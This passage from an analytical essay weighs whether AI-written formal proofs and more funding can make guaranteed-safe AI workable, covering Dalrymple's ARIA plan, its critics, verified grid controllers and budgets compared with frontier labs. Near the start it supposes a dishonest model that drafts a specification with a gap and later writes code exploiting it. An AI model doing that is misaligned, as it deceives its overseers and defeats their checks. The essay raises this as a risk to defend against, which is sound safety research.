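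Competition reduces this risk. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all produced formal proofs, and a checker accepts a valid proof from any of them. A finished proof also remains valid if the company that supplied the model raises its prices or closes. But when somebody changes the code, the proof needs repair, and the research group depends on a model again. The group can limit the damage by publishing its specifications and proofs and by using a proof language that several companies' models can write.

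Frontier developers also choose which work to do for free. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose widely used software, which benefits many people but does little to show how to verify a power-grid controller. Guaranteed-safe AI researchers can pay for proof-writing, but they can't expect the companies to work on their problems for free.

The checker protects against a dishonest model only after people have decided what theorem the code must satisfy. If the same model drafts the specification, it could leave a gap and later write code that exploits it. For example, a program proven never to crash can still send its user's passwords to a stranger. Asking a competing company's model to look for gaps should help, but two models trained on similar material may overlook the same gap.

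### Where the substitution holds

The claim is strongest for software with an exact specification, including the software around an AI system. Donaldson and researchers at EPFL in Switzerland have begun Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified infrastructure for running language models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, argues that AI-written proofs could make many such components secure, though they can't remove every risk. Most of this work is related to guaranteed-safe AI but not part of it, because it doesn't prove anything about the model's decisions.

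AI-written proofs only partly make up for scarce money and people in core guaranteed-safe AI research. AI can write proofs about a small controller once people have a sound world model and specification, and it can help them draft both. Researchers can't yet use it to prove broad safety properties of a frontier model.

CompCert, a verified compiler, gives a rough idea of how much work would remain for people if AI wrote the proofs. Donaldson divides its 42,000 lines of Coq into about 32,000 for the proof, 6,000 for the compiler and 4,000 for defining what programs in each language mean. If every line took equal effort, AI-written proofs would reduce the human work about fourfold. If AI also wrote the compiler, people would write only the 4,000 lines of definitions, about a tenth of the total.

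AI-written proofs would save less time on a grid controller than on software if modelling took a larger share of the work. If people spent half their time on the world model and specification, having AI write all the proofs could at most double their output. The roughly 200 people who know both proofs and machine learning could then do the work of 400, compared with about 2,000 if the tenfold saving for software applied.

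## Whether the resource gap defeats the strategy

OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about 1,370 times as much on research as funders spend on core guaranteed-safe AI research. A sceptic could argue from this gap that the approach is bound to fail:

1. Verified, bounded AI must become useful enough, in time, to replace unconstrained AI where it matters.
2. Making it that useful takes resources comparable to those of frontier developers.
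3. The field has a tiny fraction of those resources.
4. The fraction will not rise enough.
5. Therefore the strategy fails.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but "where it matters" is ambiguous. It could mean nearly everywhere, so that verified systems take over most of the work of general AI, or only in a few systems whose failure would be disastrous, such as power grids and the software that protects them. The resource gap is a much bigger obstacle to replacing general AI than to securing those few systems.

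### What it would take to replace general AI

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, set out his original plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. He wanted to use powerful AI to end the period in which somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous system, without building one in the process. AI models would help scientists write a world model covering everything relevant from quantum chemistry upwards. People would negotiate the safety requirements, a learning system would search for a strategy inside the world model, and a verifier would prove that the strategy met the requirements. In March 2024 Dalrymple marked the post as largely outdated because his thesis for ARIA had replaced it, but it still gives the clearest idea of what replacing unconstrained AI would involve.

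*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, gives no budget, but it reports that he expected the world model to be one of humanity's most significant science projects and to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The usual figure for building the collider is about $5 billion, which is 65 times ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI. Core funders would need 113 years to spend that much at their present rate, while OpenAI and Anthropic spend it on research in a month.

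Dalrymple's estimate may be far too low. One reader of the explanation thought it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the collider, and doubted that the approach could produce even a robot factory with a proof of safety, which seemed a minimum for useful AI. Kolly and Segerie also expected that the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. The estimate leaves out the cost of that pause, which no research grant could cover.

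Their explanation includes Dalrymple's fastest schedule. The last column shows what happened instead, based mainly on a later review of the plan by one of the two writers.

| Stage | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early research and prototypes | Third quarter of 2023 | Mostly unfinished at the time of the review |
| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Skipped |
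| Joint agreement by AI companies to invest more | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | ARIA funding and a position paper instead |
| International consortium to build the system | 2029 | Less likely to come in time, in ARIA's 2026 view |

The reviewer counted ARIA's money and the position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, as almost completing the third stage. This seems generous, since that stage was meant to get the companies themselves to invest. Even so, the reviewer concluded that the plan would probably not happen in time.

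Timing is a problem even with unlimited money. Kolly and Segerie thought the AI models helping to write the world model would have to be close to human level in most fields, and they expected AI to be able to improve itself before then. The plan would then work only if every major developer held back while the consortium finished.

### Securing a few critical systems instead

Ammann defends a smaller aim in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify, but a good fit for fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains. Success there would leave a hostile AI or a criminal with fewer ways to do damage. Each project would also be useful by itself. A water company that verifies its control software makes its customers safer even if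 no one else does the same, whereas a plan to replace general AI works only if nearly every developer joins.

Critics reply that this gives up too much. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports writing more verified software but calls it "uncompetitive" as a substitute for general AI, because hand-specified programs won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People would keep using unverified AI for the remaining tasks, so somebody would still have to deal with its risks. Limiting AI to giving answers wouldn't help either, because anyone could write a short loop that asks the AI for the best next action, carries it out and asks again.

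Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark proposed "provably safe" AI in 2023, answered in a comment on Ammann's essay. He wants a powerful AI to submit each solution with a proof, and a gatekeeper to act only on solutions whose proofs pass. This would deal with Hatfield-Dodds's loop wherever a gatekeeper is in place, but it wouldn't stop somebody from running the same AI without one. Omohundro recognised this difficulty, writing that governments might be able to control AI that needs enormous data centres, but that models small enough for a phone may soon be able to cause harm.

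Hatfield-Dodds also complained in reply to Ammann that advocates describe well-understood, closed settings when discussing feasibility, and the dangers of advanced AI when discussing importance. This is a fair criticism of the plan to replace general AI. It has less force against securing critical systems, because the feasible projects there are also valuable, although they don't directly control the most dangerous AI. Hatfield-Dodds accepted that better software security could be part of a safety agenda, but said that by itself it was "not really an AI safety agenda". The best answer in that discussion was that AI companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, and no safety plan works for long if anybody can steal the AI it depends on.

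The usefulness premise sets a very high standard for replacing general AI, and the original plan is well behind schedule. But securing a critical system only requires a verified version that is good enough for its owner to use.

### Who pays for capability and who pays for assurance

If verified AI had to match frontier models at most tasks, its builders would need an equally capable model and would also have to pay for the proofs. Competition makes that extra cost hard to afford. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checks of AI decisions or lose to rivals that did.

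The builders of a verified system don't have to train the AI themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the "core" AI is produced, because the guarantee comes from checking the system or its output. A much smaller group can therefore add the guarantee to an AI that a frontier developer has paid to train.

Ammann describes a design that keeps the proof small even when the AI is large. An advanced controller runs the power grid while a simpler, more cautious controller stands by as a backup. Before each step, a verifier checks whether the grid would still be in a state from which the backup could restore safety two steps later. If not, the backup takes over. Nobody has to prove anything about the advanced controller's long-term behaviour. But the grid runs less efficiently whenever the backup is in charge, and somebody still has to supply the world model and prove that the backup works.

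These costs depend on how complicated the grid is, not on how much OpenAI spends on training. They are also mostly one-off. A $20 million world model used for ten generations of AI would cost $2 million per generation. Verified AI for a bounded system therefore does not need resources comparable to those of frontier AI development.

A verified system can also win customers while performing worse, if they value the assurance enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unverified controller would cut the £7 billion yearly cost of balancing Britain's grid by 3%, and a verified one would cut it by 1%. The unverified controller would save £140 million more a year. But if it brought a 1% yearly chance of a blackout costing £20 billion, the expected loss would be £200 million a year, and the verified controller would be the better choice by £60 million a year. If the operator had to pay only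 a tenth of the damage, however, its expected loss would fall to £20 million a year, and it would choose the unverified controller.

The law can therefore matter more than the technology. Bengio and colleagues want developers to be liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, which would raise the operator's or developer's share of the loss. They also want frontier developers to have to show that a system's risks are acceptable by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Companies already present safety cases for aircraft, medical devices and defence software. If a regulator rejected every unverified grid controller, extra capability would be worthless in that market without verification.

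But a safety case need not contain a formal proof. A developer could rely on tests, monitoring and limits on what the system may do. Proof specialists would gain from such a law only if regulators found this evidence too weak, or if proofs became the cheaper way to satisfy regulators.

The market so far gives reason for doubt. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs of safe behaviour in the physical world would be so valuable that several examples should exist if they were remotely practical. No drone, for example, comes with a proof that it can't crash. The absence of such proofs is good evidence about physical systems but weaker evidence about software, where AI has since made proofs far cheaper and customers such as the exchange Curve have begun to buy them.

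Buyers also need to know that a proof describes the machine they are actually using. Dickson thinks this would take continuous inspection, with full access to hardware and source code, which AI companies are unlikely to allow. Ammann would instead use cryptography to tie each proof to its system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. That adds to the cost, but it would also give buyers assurance that a more capable model can't provide. For example, two rival countries could check that each other's data centres had stayed within an agreed computing limit without revealing what they had trained.

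### Whether more money would buy more guarantees

The field's share of resources is tiny, but this gap matters only if more money would produce more guarantees. A shortage of capable teams, people who understand the mathematics, or solvable problems could prevent that.

The cancelled £18 million grant is only weak evidence of a shortage of teams, and the history of the original plan is more informative. Dalrymple secured ARIA's budget before anyone had finished the prototypes that were supposed to come first. One was a simple video game, modelled on Super Mario, to demonstrate infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory for reasoning when some probabilities are unknown. The game would have cost a small fraction of ARIA's budget, yet two years later the reviewer knew of no public version.

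The reviewer thought if the game were easy to make, it should already have existed, and if it were hard, people needed to know. The lack of prototypes was the reviewer's main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. Someone who had studied the theory for six months couldn't work out what the game was supposed to be. Another sceptic wanted small tests of the plan's weakest assumptions first, and thought most of the money had gone to mathematical foundations. According to a comment on Kolly and Segerie's explanation, a later ARIA call did ask for a demonstration in a video game.

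Expertise was scarce too. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, told Kolly and Segerie that only three people in the world fully understood the series of posts explaining it. A world model written in that framework would need many scientists able to check it. Funding can pay for their training, but the training would take more than a year.

Some problems may persist regardless of funding. Dickson illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software before it reached Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis faulty software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Even a hundredfold increase in spending on software proofs would not lower it further, because the remaining failures have other causes.

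Dickson makes a similar argument about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesis machines could come with a proof that they can't make anything dangerous. Dickson objects that predicting how a new virus affects people would take a simulation of the whole body over several years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Experts have already put millions of hours into such modelling, so he doubts that AI would bring a breakthrough soon, even if it added several orders of magnitude more expert-level labour.

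Advocates reply that Dickson has chosen a question that takes more computation than necessary. Omohundro proposes a list of DNA sequences approved by a biosafety board. The proof would then only have to show that the machine makes nothing outside the list, without simulating the body. Ammann would test new sequences by modelling whether any of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, which requires simulating a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. Her test would reject some useful gene therapies, but she accepts these false alarms to keep the calculation tractable.

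Both replies show how a cheaper specification can make the same money achieve more, but they also narrow what the proof guarantees. Omohundro's guarantee is only as good as the board's judgement. Ammann's test may miss DNA that does harm without a virus, such as a sequence inserted directly into a cell's genome, which Dickson mentions as a possibility.

Dalrymple and colleagues also have a more general answer to doubts about world models. They argue that an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. But the AI's own model could consist of numbers that no person can read, so the argument gives little idea of what an auditable model would cost.

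Extra effort can bring quick progress on a well-defined problem. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, a ten-thousandfold increase in five years. Frontier models are still far too large to verify, but a million neurons may be enough for many physical controllers.

Money for proofs could also fund other safety work. Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a safety proof, people still have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why. Ammann answers that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that hers makes them explicit so that people can check them. Threat modelling also makes assumptions explicit, and it costs less. A formal model is worth the extra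 money when a machine has to check more possibilities than people can, as with a controller that acts every minute of the year.

### How far funding could rise

One per cent of a frontier developer's research budget would greatly increase the field's funding. The table compares that share with the ARIA programme's annual average of $19.2 million.

| Research budget | Yearly rate | One per cent | Multiple of ARIA's average year |
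|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research compute, 2025 | $4.4 billion | $44 million | 2.3 |
| Anthropic research compute, first half of 2026 | $11.9 billion | $119 million | 6 |
| Anthropic research compute, third quarter of 2026 | $26.2 billion | $262 million | 14 |
| OpenAI research and development, early 2026 | $34.4 billion | $344 million | 18 |

OpenAI could match ARIA's average annual funding with less than 0.06% of its research and development budget, or about five hours' spending. If it gave 1%, core funding would rise from $44.3 million to about $388 million a year, but OpenAI would still spend 88 times that amount on its other research. No realistic donation will be enough if the strategy requires parity with frontier AI funding.

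The field couldn't currently use that much money well anyway. If all of the roughly 200 people who know both proofs and machine learning worked on guarantees, at $250,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year. If they worked in teams of four and each team spent as much on computing as ARIA allows in its cybersecurity call, the 50 teams would need another $85 million. The total of $135 million is three times current core funding but only 0.4% of OpenAI's research and development budget.

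Companies have a commercial reason to fund one part of this work, AI that writes proofs, because they can train their models on proof tasks. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But AI that writes proofs is already plentiful, and companies have much less reason to fund a world model of Britain's grid.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use, an amount they described as comparable to spending on capabilities. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Several of them, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, work in the field and could benefit from such funding.

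A third of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined research spending would be about $20 billion a year, or 456 times current core funding. Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its research compute more than fivefold from the 6% it reported for a week in July 2026. The call to spend a third on safety was only an appeal, and a company that followed it alone could fall behind its rivals. It therefore came with proposals for liability and safety cases, which would apply to every developer.

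Even full compliance might do little for guaranteed-safe AI research. The call lists oversight, robustness, interpretability and several kinds of evaluation among its research priorities, but not formal proof, so companies could spend the whole third on the listed subjects. But if 1% of that money went to guarantees, the field would receive about $200 million a year, more than the $135 million it could readily use.

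Governments could also close much of that smaller gap. One per cent of DARPA's requested budget for 2027 would be $50 million, enough to more than double core funding. A second ARIA programme of the maximum size (£100 million over four years) would add $32.5 million a year.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if somebody makes one that meets set conditions. Britain could, for instance, promise £50 million for the first neural grid controller that has an independently checked certificate and runs safely for a year. The government wouldn't have to pick a team in advance, and it would pay nothing if every team failed. But a university group would still need grants or investors to cover several years of salaries before it could collect the money.

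A small programme could also succeed by changing how others spend their money. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* describes this as a main motive for Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, because a credible route to safe AI would give developers an alternative to racing one another. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann also hopes that working systems will change what engineers and regulators think is possible, though she expects this influence to build slowly.

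For critical infrastructure, such influence can spread one customer at a time. A grid operator that sees a verified controller working elsewhere can buy one without waiting for OpenAI or a foreign government to agree. Dalrymple's original plan was much more demanding. It required verification to work soon enough that switching to it would benefit a coalition large enough to carry out the plan. A demonstration on one country's grid would fall far short of convincing that coalition.
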